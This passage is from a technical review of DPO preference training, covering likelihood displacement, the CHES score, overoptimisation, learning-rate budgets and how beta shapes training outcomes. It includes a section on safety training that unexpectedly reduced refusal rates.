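For longer responses, the theory adds inner products between hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues proved that the change in the chosen response's log-probability depends on the products of its embeddings with those of the rejected response, and on the products of its own embeddings with one another. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average more than 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they replaced all of them with 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

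CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula resembles the condition under which a gradient step lowers that probability, but it uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. It takes much less computation, because the model only has to process each pair once, without any training.

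They tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback as they had tested edit distance, by training a separate model for one epoch on 512 pairs at each of five score levels. For every model they tried, CHES ranked the subsets perfectly, from those where chosen responses became more likely to those where they became much less likely. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings failed this test, as edit distance had. This suggests that similarity throughout the responses matters, not just at the end.

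One drawback is that CHES depends on response length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. To filter data without favouring particular lengths, Razin and colleagues also defined a version that divides each sum by the length of its response.

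### When training to refuse teaches a model to comply

The most serious case of harmful displacement comes from an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse more of them. They had each model write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferable to answers. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used a reward model to choose between them.

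DPO was meant to raise the refusal rate but lowered it. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. There was no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

Most of the pairs consisted of two refusals, the long-text counterpart of "No" and "Never". Two refusals differ in ways that have little to do with refusing, so training on the difference can move probability towards compliance. The length-normalised CHES score tended to be higher for two refusals or two answers than for a refusal paired with an answer. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of answers, the refusal rate dropped about as much as with the full dataset.

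They then compared two remedies. Adding an SFT term to the loss, computed on the chosen responses, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the SFT term, because filtering also reduced the amount of training. SORRY-Bench supplied about 370 training pairs, or 12 batches of 32, and five per cent of those is about 18 pairs, or a single update. Less training alone cannot explain why refusals increased, so the selected pairs must have taught the model something useful. But less training could partly explain why the filtered run avoided damage, and a run on a random 5 per cent of the pairs would show how much.

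The learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was also unusually high, at ten times Zephyr's. Razin and colleagues tried five rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and used the largest one at which the loss ended lower than it started. Their single-prompt runs show that displacement occurs at much lower rates, but the refusal experiment does not show how many refusals a model would lose at Zephyr's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The refusal experiment is also another case in which the loss improved while the model got worse.

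### How often is displacement harmful?

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and similar methods have often improved models' general ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement "may often be benign" in such settings. For example, a question about how to plan a holiday has many good answers, and a model that shifts from one to another is no worse.

They expect more harm in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement should be catastrophic. This seems too strong, because even a problem with one correct answer can have a huge number of differently worded correct solutions. A 300-token solution with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, so the model would almost never reproduce it word for word, before or after DPO. If that solution becomes less likely while other correct solutions become more likely,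 the model's accuracy can stay the same or improve.

The log-probability of the chosen response is therefore a weak measure of harm, because the model's behaviour depends on the total probability of all good responses, not just that one. Sampling from the model measures that total more directly. In the refusal experiment, the damage showed up when a separate model judged whether sampled responses were refusals.

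## Is the harm done by large steps or by moving too far in total?

At the low learning rates that most DPO recipes use, the clearest harm comes from moving too far in total. Quality often rises early in a run and then falls, even though no single step is large. At rates closer to those of SFT, individual steps probably also do damage, but this is hard to demonstrate because larger steps also move the model further in total.

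A learning rate can be too high in two ways. Individual steps may be so large that the gradient no longer predicts their effect, or each step may be harmless while the run as a whole ends too far from the reference model. If the steps are too large, the developer needs a lower rate and can then train for as long as before. If the run goes too far, stopping it earlier would work just as well as lowering the rate, and a lower rate with proportionally more steps would not help.

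### Displacement without any step size

Large steps cannot be the only cause of likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues derived it for infinitely small ones. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* by analyzing only where training could end.

The RLHF objective behind DPO penalises drift from the reference model across all possible responses. Pipano and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that covers only the responses in the preference dataset, and showed that this weaker objective leads to the same DPO loss. Minimising that loss therefore does not guarantee that drift is limited on responses outside the dataset.

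Under the weaker penalty, moving probability to a response outside the dataset earns that response's reward and costs nothing. Suppose the best outside response has reward r̂, at least as high as the reward r of any response in the dataset. If training multiplies the probability of a dataset response by t, the best t maximises

t(r − r̂) − βt log t

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log t = −1 − (r̂ − r)/β

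Every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, then loses at least 1 nat. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, it loses 11 nats.

Solutions of the original RLHF objective also minimise the loss, so displacement is not inevitable. But even perfect optimisation can end in displacement, so a lower learning rate can only limit how far a run moves towards it.

### Quality can fall at a low learning rate

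Researchers first measured this kind of decline in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges and used its labels to train a second, proxy reward model. Optimising too hard against the proxy lowered the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

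and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For small changes, d is roughly proportional to the distance moved in the parameters.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would behave the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Reddit summaries and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO with two other direct preference objectives: IPO, which pulls βΔ towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing once βΔ passes a threshold. They tried seven values of β for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

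As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell with all three losses, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. A curve in d fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so using d instead of KL mattered more than the curve's exact shape. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline, so longer summaries did not fully explain it.

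The loosely constrained runs, which used small values of β, did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as KL kept growing. With about 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the first 150 were warm-up. The models therefore deteriorated before they had seen any pair twice, at a learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as Zephyr's) that many developers treat as safe.

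Win rates also rose at first as the chosen responses lost log-probability, and fell only once that loss grew larger. Pythia models are small and old, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH.

Pipano and colleagues found a steeper decline over several epochs. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on Reddit summaries, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.01. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained model won 51.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model after one epoch, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. The learning rate declined linearly during training. If it reached zero at the end of the fourth epoch, as is usual, it was at most half its peak during the last two epochs, when the win rate fell by about ten points. Large steps are therefore an unlikely cause of that fall, though overfitting to repeated pairs may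 have contributed.

The changes in probability also look more like steady drift than instability. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent continued to become less likely in every later one. Unstable steps would more likely have made their probabilities rise and fall. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, however, only 35.6 per cent became less likely in every epoch.

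### Signals for stopping early

If the harm comes from moving too far in total, a developer can avoid it by stopping training in time, but the training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs was strongly related to win rate.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models for one epoch at peak learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. They used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other companies' models. The best results usually came at intermediate log-probabilities, not where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. In the DPO and IPO runs with the largest margins, quality declined after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway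 through the epoch on UltraFeedback.

These learning rates are 10 to 20 times Zephyr's, yet win rates improved early in training. If every step at these rates had been destructive, the models should have deteriorated as soon as warm-up ended, at step 128. They deteriorated later, which better fits a limit on how far a model can move in total before it gets worse.

One warning sign was the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when they have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose as the tokens of chosen responses became less dominant, and the models' output became more varied. Entropy later fell as other tokens began to dominate. This reversal often coincided with the peak in win rate. The later fall is consistent with the squeezing effect, but the early rise is the opposite of what that effect would produce.

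With a hinge loss similar to SLiC, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens fell. The models then sampled unlikely tokens more often, which can cause errors such as switching language in the middle of a response.

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, though the right threshold probably differs between models. The best stopping point also depends on what the model is for. Models that gave chosen responses a higher log-probability did better on factual questions, so a developer who cares most about factual recall may want to stop sooner. The value of β affects how precisely one has to time the stop.

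### Learning rate, steps, epochs and batch size form one budget

A run over D pairs for E epochs in batches of B takes N = DE/B steps. Adam moves each parameter by at most about α per step, so the furthest a parameter can travel is roughly

αN = αDE/B

If the rate changes during the run, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces αN. Doubling the rate, doubling the number of epochs, or halving the batch size doubles this limit. The Olmo 3 developers relied on the same idea when they tuned learning rate and dataset size together.

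Real runs travel less far because successive steps partly cancel. If each step pointed in a random direction, the distance would grow as α√N, so halving the rate and doubling the number of steps would shorten it by about 30 per cent. If all the steps pointed the same way, that change would leave the distance the same. A developer who cuts the batch size from 128 to 32 and keeps the number of epochs takes four times as many steps, and would have to reduce the rate by a factor of between two and four to travel the same distance.

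Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO for 150 steps of 128 pairs, about half an epoch of their dataset. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ and β was 0.05. The table gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps for this run and for others that also updated all the model's parameters. The totals are estimates, and the one for Shi and colleagues assumes the lower of their two learning rates and a linear decline.

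| Run | Peak rate | Steps | Sum of rates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,170 | 0.00005 | Better at programming and competition mathematics |
| Rafailov and colleagues, a quarter of an epoch | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 180 | 0.00005 | Best point for loosely constrained runs |
| Rafailov and colleagues, full epoch | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 720 | 0.0003 | Worse than after a quarter |
| Khorasani and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.00014 | Won 59.4% of comparisons with the starting model |
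| Shi and colleagues, up to the decline | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.004 | Runs with the largest margins began to get worse |

There is no universal limit. The Command R models started to decline at a total about 70 times higher than the Pythia models did. The runs differed in model, data, β and optimiser, any of which could change how much a given parameter movement alters the responses. The total is more useful within a single set-up, for estimating how a change in one setting can compensate for a change in another.

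### The SmolTulu study of learning rate and batch size

For a fixed dataset and number of epochs, the budget depends only on α/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Alrashed (2024), in *SmolTulu*, studied this ratio while adapting the Tülu 3 recipe to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Alrashed hypothesized that small models need larger updates per example, especially for reasoning.

Alrashed trained two versions for one epoch each with a length-normalised form of DPO. The first used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 12, and the second used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 32, so the first had 4.3 times the budget. Even the second had four times the ratio of learning rate to batch size of Tülu 3 8B, which used the same rate with batches of 128. Zephyr also used that rate, but its smaller batches and extra epochs gave it 12 times as many steps per pair as Tülu 3 8B.

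Of the two finished SmolTulu models, the one with the higher ratio was much better at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The other was better at ARC, a set of science questions. But their SFT stages had also used different settings, with ratios more than 100 times apart. Comparing each model with its own SFT version gives a different result.

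| Test | Higher ratio, SFT → DPO | Change | Lower ratio, SFT → DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 51.6 | +2.6 | 42.8 → 44.7 | +1.9 |
| IFEval | 61.0 → 67.7 | +6.7 | 47.8 → 56.6 | +8.8 |
| ARC | 51.0 → 51.5 | +0.5 | 55.6 → 57.1 | +1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 → 61.1 | −0.4 | 67.5 → 64.2 | −3.3 |

Most of the difference between the models existed before DPO. DPO changed the scores by similar amounts at both ratios, and the largest loss, on the common-sense test HellaSwag, came at the lower ratio. Alrashed acknowledges that the SFT model may influence the result of DPO and that a full answer would need many more runs. The study's only full grid of learning rates and batch sizes was for SFT, on a model with 135 million parameters. For DPO, the results suggest only that a fourfold change in budget can do little harm when both budgets are modest.

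### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

An ordinary learning-rate sweep cannot show whether the harm comes from large steps or from moving too far in total. The number of steps is fixed, so runs with larger steps can also move further. For example, SmolLM3's extended thinking got worse at every learning rate above 2 × 10⁻⁶, which either cause could explain.

A better experiment would compare runs at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The researcher would train at several learning rates with the same data, batch size and β, save many checkpoints from each run, and plot quality against √KL. If the curves coincided, quality would depend only on distance from the reference model, and low rates would be useful mainly because they make it easier to stop at the right distance. If high rates gave lower quality at the same KL, large steps would be doing additional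 harm. The experiment would need several random seeds, since a single bad step could ruin one run but not another.

The over-optimisation experiments come close to answering this question, but none compares learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against √KL, varying β at a single learning rate. Pipano and colleagues also used one rate. Shi and colleagues used two, but their analysis compares losses and regularisation settings.

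At a high enough learning rate, the two explanations also merge, because a single step can move the model too far. By the earlier estimate from Kruzhilov's logs, one step at an SFT rate could carry a batch well past saturation. In that case, there may be no checkpoint between too little training and too much. The gradient would also change long before the end of such a step, so one large step is not equivalent to many small ones. This is the best reason to think that step size itself matters at SFT rates, but it comes from a calculation, not a comparison of trained models.

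A developer whose run failed at a high learning rate can do a rough version of the experiment by testing its early checkpoints. If one of them is as good as the best model from a low-rate run, the failed run went on too long. If none improves on the starting model, large steps are the more likely cause. For a fair comparison, the developer can first train each early checkpoint briefly while reducing the rate to zero, because the low-rate run usually ended with the same kind of decay.

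## What does beta control in practice?

β is meant to stop a model from getting worse by moving too far from its reference model. Over the range most developers use, a smaller β lets the model move further, as theory predicts. But β also changes the size of the gradient, so it doesn't determine the distance by itself. With plain SGD, a very small β can leave the model almost where it started.

### Two opposite descriptions

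Rafailov and colleagues introduced β as the parameter "controlling the deviation" from the reference model. Lambert's textbook goes further and describes β as explicitly setting the KL distance, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that β. On this reading, raising β keeps a model closer to its reference.

Some recent papers describe β as having the opposite effect. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with staying closer to the reference model.

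*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that β is both the coefficient on the KL penalty in the RLHF objective and the multiplier of the margin in the DPO loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this multiplier as the inverse temperature of a binary classifier, so a larger β turns the same margin into a more confident prediction. At a margin of 10 nats, the modelled probability of the recorded preference is 0.73 if β is 0.1 and 0.993 if β is 0.5.

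*SP^2DPO* is right that a larger β sharpens the boundary between the two responses. The classifier then becomes confident at a smaller margin, so the gradient on that pair shrinks sooner and the model tends to end up closer to its reference. A larger β strengthens the updates only early in training, and only if the optimiser's step size depends on the size of the gradient.

### The optimum, the saturation point and the gradient

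β does three things at once. Suppose a developer lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01.

- The optimum of the ideal objective moves further away. If 80 people in 100 prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is ln 4 / β, which rises from 14 nats to 139.
- Pairs saturate later, at a margin of 294 nats instead of 29.
- The gradient shrinks. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin has size βσ(−βΔ), which starts at β/2 and so falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

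The first two changes let the model move further, while the third slows it down.

β affects the optimal model less than the theory suggests. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses, one of which people always prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can only represent this preference with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal model gives the other response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Small samples can produce the same result by chance, because the recorded votes may be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, three voters will all agree about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous.

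Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because its reward model usually underfits such data, which keeps the reward gap finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. On a typical dataset with one label per pair, β therefore mostly controls how quickly the loss saturates and how large the gradient is, and its effect depends on when training stops. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can still keep margins finite, since the model has to fit all of them with the same parameters.

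Even in theory, β depends on both the KL penalty and the noise in annotators' choices. Kruzhilov writes it as λ/s, where λ is the penalty in the RLHF objective and s measures the noise. The usual derivation sets s to 1. The preference data can only determine the ratio, so a sweep over β cannot distinguish a change in the penalty from a change in the assumed noise. The same β also implies a different penalty for a dataset with consistent labels than for one with erratic labels.

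### What happened when only β changed

Kruzhilov tested how these effects combine by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, at many values of β. The main runs used LoRA and plain SGD, with batches of 24 pairs, six epochs and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. SGD makes the effect of gradient size easier to see than AdamW does.

The initial gradients were roughly proportional to β, as the formula predicts. Their average size per parameter was 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at a β of 0.0005 and 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.001. The gradients divided by β agreed to within about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range of β.

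The distance from the reference model did not vary with beta as the standard explanation implies. The table shows the KL divergence per token and the average margin on held-out pairs, both measured at the epoch where each run best separated those pairs.

| β | KL per token (nats) | Average margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
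| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

Lowering β increases the KL divergence only until β reaches about 0.0025. Below that, the divergence collapses. The model trained at 0.002 drifted further than the one trained at 0.01, with a KL of 0.83 against 0.54, but the one trained at 0.0005 barely moved.

Most published β values for ordinary DPO are 0.01 or higher, and in that part of the table a higher β lowers the KL divergence, as the textbook account predicts. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the final KL clearly depended on β in their over-optimisation experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The size of the effect is less predictable. Raising β tenfold from 0.02 to 0.2 would cut the margin tenfold if every run reached the same value of βΔ, but in Kruzhilov's sweep the margin fell only threefold, while the KL divergence fell about fifteenfold.

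The direction of β's effect may also vary from pair to pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* examines how each pair's logit changes when β is slightly larger or smaller. A lower β separates the two responses more clearly if the logit falls steadily as β rises, and less clearly if the logit rises steadily. The method uses this distinction to choose a KL penalty for each pair.

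### A model of where training stops

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a model of a single pair. Training on the pair effectively stops once the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that ends a run in practice, including noise, learning-rate decay and the limited number of steps. The stopping condition is

βσ(−βΔ) = τ

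Since σ(−βΔ) is 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), this rearranges to e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, which gives the final margin:

Δ* = (1/β) ln(β/τ − 1)

The formula applies only if β is greater than 2τ. At or below that value, the derivative starts at or below the tolerance, so the model predicts no training. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above 2τ, Δ* rises to a peak at a β of about 4.6τ and then declines. The table applies the formula with τ = 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated for the HelpSteer3 runs.

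| β | Derivative at the start (β/2) | β/τ − 1 | Predicted margin Δ* (nats) | βΔ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.67 | 0 (dead zone) | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 2.33 | 424 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 15.7 | 275 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 166 | 51 | 5.11 |

At a β of 0.001, the starting derivative of 0.0005 is already below the tolerance. The predicted margin is largest, at 464 nats, when β is 0.0028. Above that value, the margin falls more slowly than 1/β because a larger β also raises the starting derivative, so training continues to a higher βΔ. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the predicted margin by a factor of 5.4, while 1/β falls by a factor of 10.

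The model gets the shape of the curve right but overestimates its height. The average margins at a β of 0.002 and 0.01 were 122 and 75 nats, a little over a quarter of the predictions. One reason is that real pairs differ widely. At a β of 0.0025, half of the held-out pairs had margins below 87 nats, while the top 5 per cent exceeded 708. Kruzhilov estimated τ twice from the same sweep, first from the position of the peak and then from the shape of the curve. The estimates agree to within about 6 per cent, which is a check of consistency but doesn't test the model's predictions on new data.

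The margin still grows in the dead zone, reaching 28 nats at a β of 0.001. A simpler calculation accounts for this. With SGD and an unsaturated pair, each step adds about α(β/2)G² to the margin, where α is the learning rate and G is the length of the margin's gradient. Kruzhilov measured a G of about 250 for the average margin of a batch at the start of training, and the learning rates sum to about 0.91 over the run. If G stayed constant, the final margin would be about 28,000β, or 14 nats at a β of 0.0005 and 28 at 0.001. The measured values are 16 and 28.

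This agreement is partly luck, because G changed during training and differs between batches. Still, it suggests that the models in the dead zone were mostly learning slowly, not stuck. If so, a longer run or a higher learning rate would move the peak to a smaller β, and a developer could not treat 0.0025 as a property of the model or the data.

### Nearly equal losses can hide very different models

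The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so very different models can have the same loss. A margin of 100 nats with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

A small β also makes a run look as if it has learned nothing. At a β of 0.001, a pair with a margin of 28 nats has a loss of 0.679, barely below the starting value of 0.693. At a β of 0.2, a pair with a margin of only 15 nats has a loss of about 0.05.

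Kruzhilov deliberately produced nearly matching losses by keeping the product of β and the learning rate constant. Two groups of Qwen3 runs on UltraFeedback used SGD, one with a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, the other with a β of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. After six epochs, their validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, averaged over four seeds. But their KL divergences per token differed almost threefold, at 0.81 and 0.28.

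With SGD, each step changes the margin Δ in proportion to αβσ(−βΔ). At first σ(−βΔ) is close to one half in both runs, so their margins grow at the same rate, and βΔ grows twice as fast in the run with the larger β. Its loss therefore falls faster, reaching 0.566 after half an epoch against 0.573 for the other run. But its σ(−βΔ) also shrinks sooner, which slows the growth of its margin and lets the other run catch up in βΔ. Once βΔ is about equal in the two runs, their losses are too, although the run with the smaller β has about twice the margin.

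KL grows with the square of the distance for small changes, so a twofold difference in margin would suggest about a fourfold difference in KL. The measured ratio varied between 2.9 and 4.1 during training. Kruzhilov's other comparisons show that the square relationship is only a rough guide.

| Model and data | β in the two runs | Largest gap in validation loss | Ratio of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
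| Qwen3 4B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.005 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.003 | about 10 |
| Ministral 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.008 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Anthropic-HH | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.03 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

On Anthropic-HH the losses did not match closely, so keeping the product of β and learning rate constant does not guarantee that they will. Kruzhilov suggests that the mismatch comes from the dataset's noisier preferences and from how far both models had moved, which was at least 1 nat per token.

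The hidden difference affected quality. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the models trained at a β of 0.02 had a length-controlled win rate of 62.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.6 per cent for those trained at 0.01. The 0.02 models also followed precise instructions slightly better. A developer who chose between the two settings by validation loss would have picked 0.01, the worse one, because its loss was 0.0009 lower.

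Any sweep that ranks values of β by DPO loss has the same problem. KL divergences or margins in nats measure how far each model has moved, but not its quality.

### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes rewriting the loss so that β no longer scales the gradient. The DPO loss is an example of the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), with z = −βΔ. Subtracting its starting value, ln 2, and dividing by β gives the centred-softplus loss:

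(1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2]

This loss starts at zero. Its derivative with respect to the margin is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. β still determines how soon a pair saturates, but the learning rate alone now sets the size of the first SGD step. Applied to this loss, the stopping model gives

Δ* = (1/β) ln((1 − τ)/τ)

where τ is now a tolerance for σ(−βΔ) alone. The dead zone and the peak disappear, and the final margin is proportional to 1/β.

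As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the straight line −Δ/2, which never saturates and has no lower bound. Only outside limits, such as the learning rate and the length of the run, then restrain the model. Kruzhilov included this case in some runs and found it less stable than any run with a positive β, so it is not a recommended default.

For any positive β, the rewritten loss has the same minimisers as DPO, since subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number cannot change which model has the lowest loss. With SGD, it also gives the same updates if the developer multiplies the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov tested this equivalence on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs. Ordinary DPO had an average length-controlled win rate of 54.7 per cent and the rewritten loss had 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kruzhilov does not claim that the rewritten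 loss beats a well-tuned DPO run.

The rewritten loss is easier to compare across β. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the ordinary training losses overlapped, but the rewritten ones ended at −17.5 and −9.0, correctly showing that one model had moved about twice as far as the other. However, two models with the same margin can get different values. At a margin of 100 nats, the rewritten loss is −38 if β is 0.01 and −28 if β is 0.02, because the pair is closer to saturation at the larger β.

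The effect of β on the first SGD steps in IPO also depends on how the loss is written. In their over-optimisation paper, Rafailov and colleagues write it as (βΔ − 1)², whose derivative at the start has size 2β. In his comparison of losses, Kruzhilov lists it as (Δ − 1/(2β))², whose derivative at the start has size 1/β. Lowering β therefore weakens the first steps in Rafailov's version and strengthens them in Kruzhilov's, although it raises the target margin in both. The target margins also differ by a factor of two, so a β value may need converting even between two versions of IPO.

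### How much of this survives AdamW

Most developers train with AdamW, which removes most of β's effect on step size. Kruzhilov calculates that, at the start of training, β must fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the Qwen3 model and 10⁻⁴ for the Mamba-2 model before AdamW's steps shrink by 10 per cent.

AdamW also has a dead zone, but it lies far below normal β settings. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 on UltraFeedback with AdamW and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the models stayed close to the reference at a β of 10⁻⁶ or less but clearly learned at 0.001. So the SGD peak at 0.0025 isn't a reason to avoid a β of 0.001 with AdamW.

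Kruzhilov expects AdamW to mostly restore the relation in which the final margin is proportional to 1/β, provided that training reaches saturation. In runs with AdamW and the centred-softplus loss at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models with a β of 0 and 0.002 moved most and the one with 0.015 moved least, which at least matches the direction of that relation. Ordinary DPO should behave similarly, because AdamW largely ignores the division by β in the centred-softplus loss.

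With AdamW, raising β therefore mainly slows learning later in training. While βΔ is small, runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 weight all pairs almost equally and take nearly the same steps. They start to differ only when the margins become large enough for pairs to saturate at the higher β. If a high learning rate damages the model before then, raising β will not help much.

At the other extreme, a tiny β may never limit how far the model moves. With the *NeMo-Aligner* recipe's β of 0.0003, a pair would saturate only at a margin of nearly 10,000 nats, which no normal run reaches. The recipe's low learning rate and limited number of steps must have kept the model close to its reference instead.

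Under AdamW, switching to the centred-softplus loss can make gradient clipping more frequent. Dividing the loss by a β of 0.01 makes every gradient 100 times as large, so a clipping limit that rarely applied before may apply at every step. To keep the old behaviour, a developer would need to raise the limit by the same factor.

All of Kruzhilov's evidence comes from LoRA training of models with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters on three preference datasets. The algebra holds for any model, but the position of the peak, the AdamW thresholds and the KL ratios could differ for larger models or full fine-tuning.

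### Why published values run from 0.01 to 10

Published values of β for DPO and related losses mostly lie between 0.01 and 10. Much of this range comes from a difference in units. Ordinary DPO multiplies β by a difference in summed log-probabilities, while length-normalised losses multiply it by a difference in per-token averages, which is much smaller.

The conversion is simple if both responses have L tokens. The average margin per token is then Δ/L, so the length-normalised loss is

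−log σ(β_avg · Δ/L)

This equals the ordinary DPO loss with β = β_avg / L. In the running example with 300-token responses, a length-normalised β of 5 corresponds to a β of 5/300, or about 0.017, on the summed loss. The table gives the equivalent β for other lengths.

| Tokens in each response | β_avg = 2 | β_avg = 5 | β_avg = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
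| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

For 300-token responses, a length-normalised β of 5 is six times looser than DPO's usual β of 0.1, even though the number is 50 times larger. The pairs saturate at a margin of about 177 nats instead of 29. Matching a β of 0.1 would require a length-normalised β of 30.

A β copied from one loss to the other can therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds. With a β of 5 on the summed loss, a 300-token pair would saturate at a margin of 0.6 nats, after an average change of 0.001 nats per token. With a β of 0.1 on the averaged loss, the same pair would saturate only at a margin of about 8,800 nats, so β would hardly restrain the model.

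### Where the conversion breaks down

No single factor converts a length-normalised β to a summed β across a whole dataset, because responses vary in length. A length-normalised β of 5 acts like a summed β of 0.1 on a pair of 50-token responses and 0.005 on a pair of 1,000-token responses. The short pair saturates at 29 nats and the long one at 589. Ordinary DPO applies the same β to both pairs, so it cannot reproduce this difference.

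When the two responses in a pair differ in length, no single β on the summed loss can reproduce the length-normalised loss. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400. With β = 5, the length-normalised loss multiplies the change in the chosen log-probability by 5/200, or 0.025, and the change in the rejected one by 5/400, or 0.0125. The summed loss multiplies both changes by the same β.

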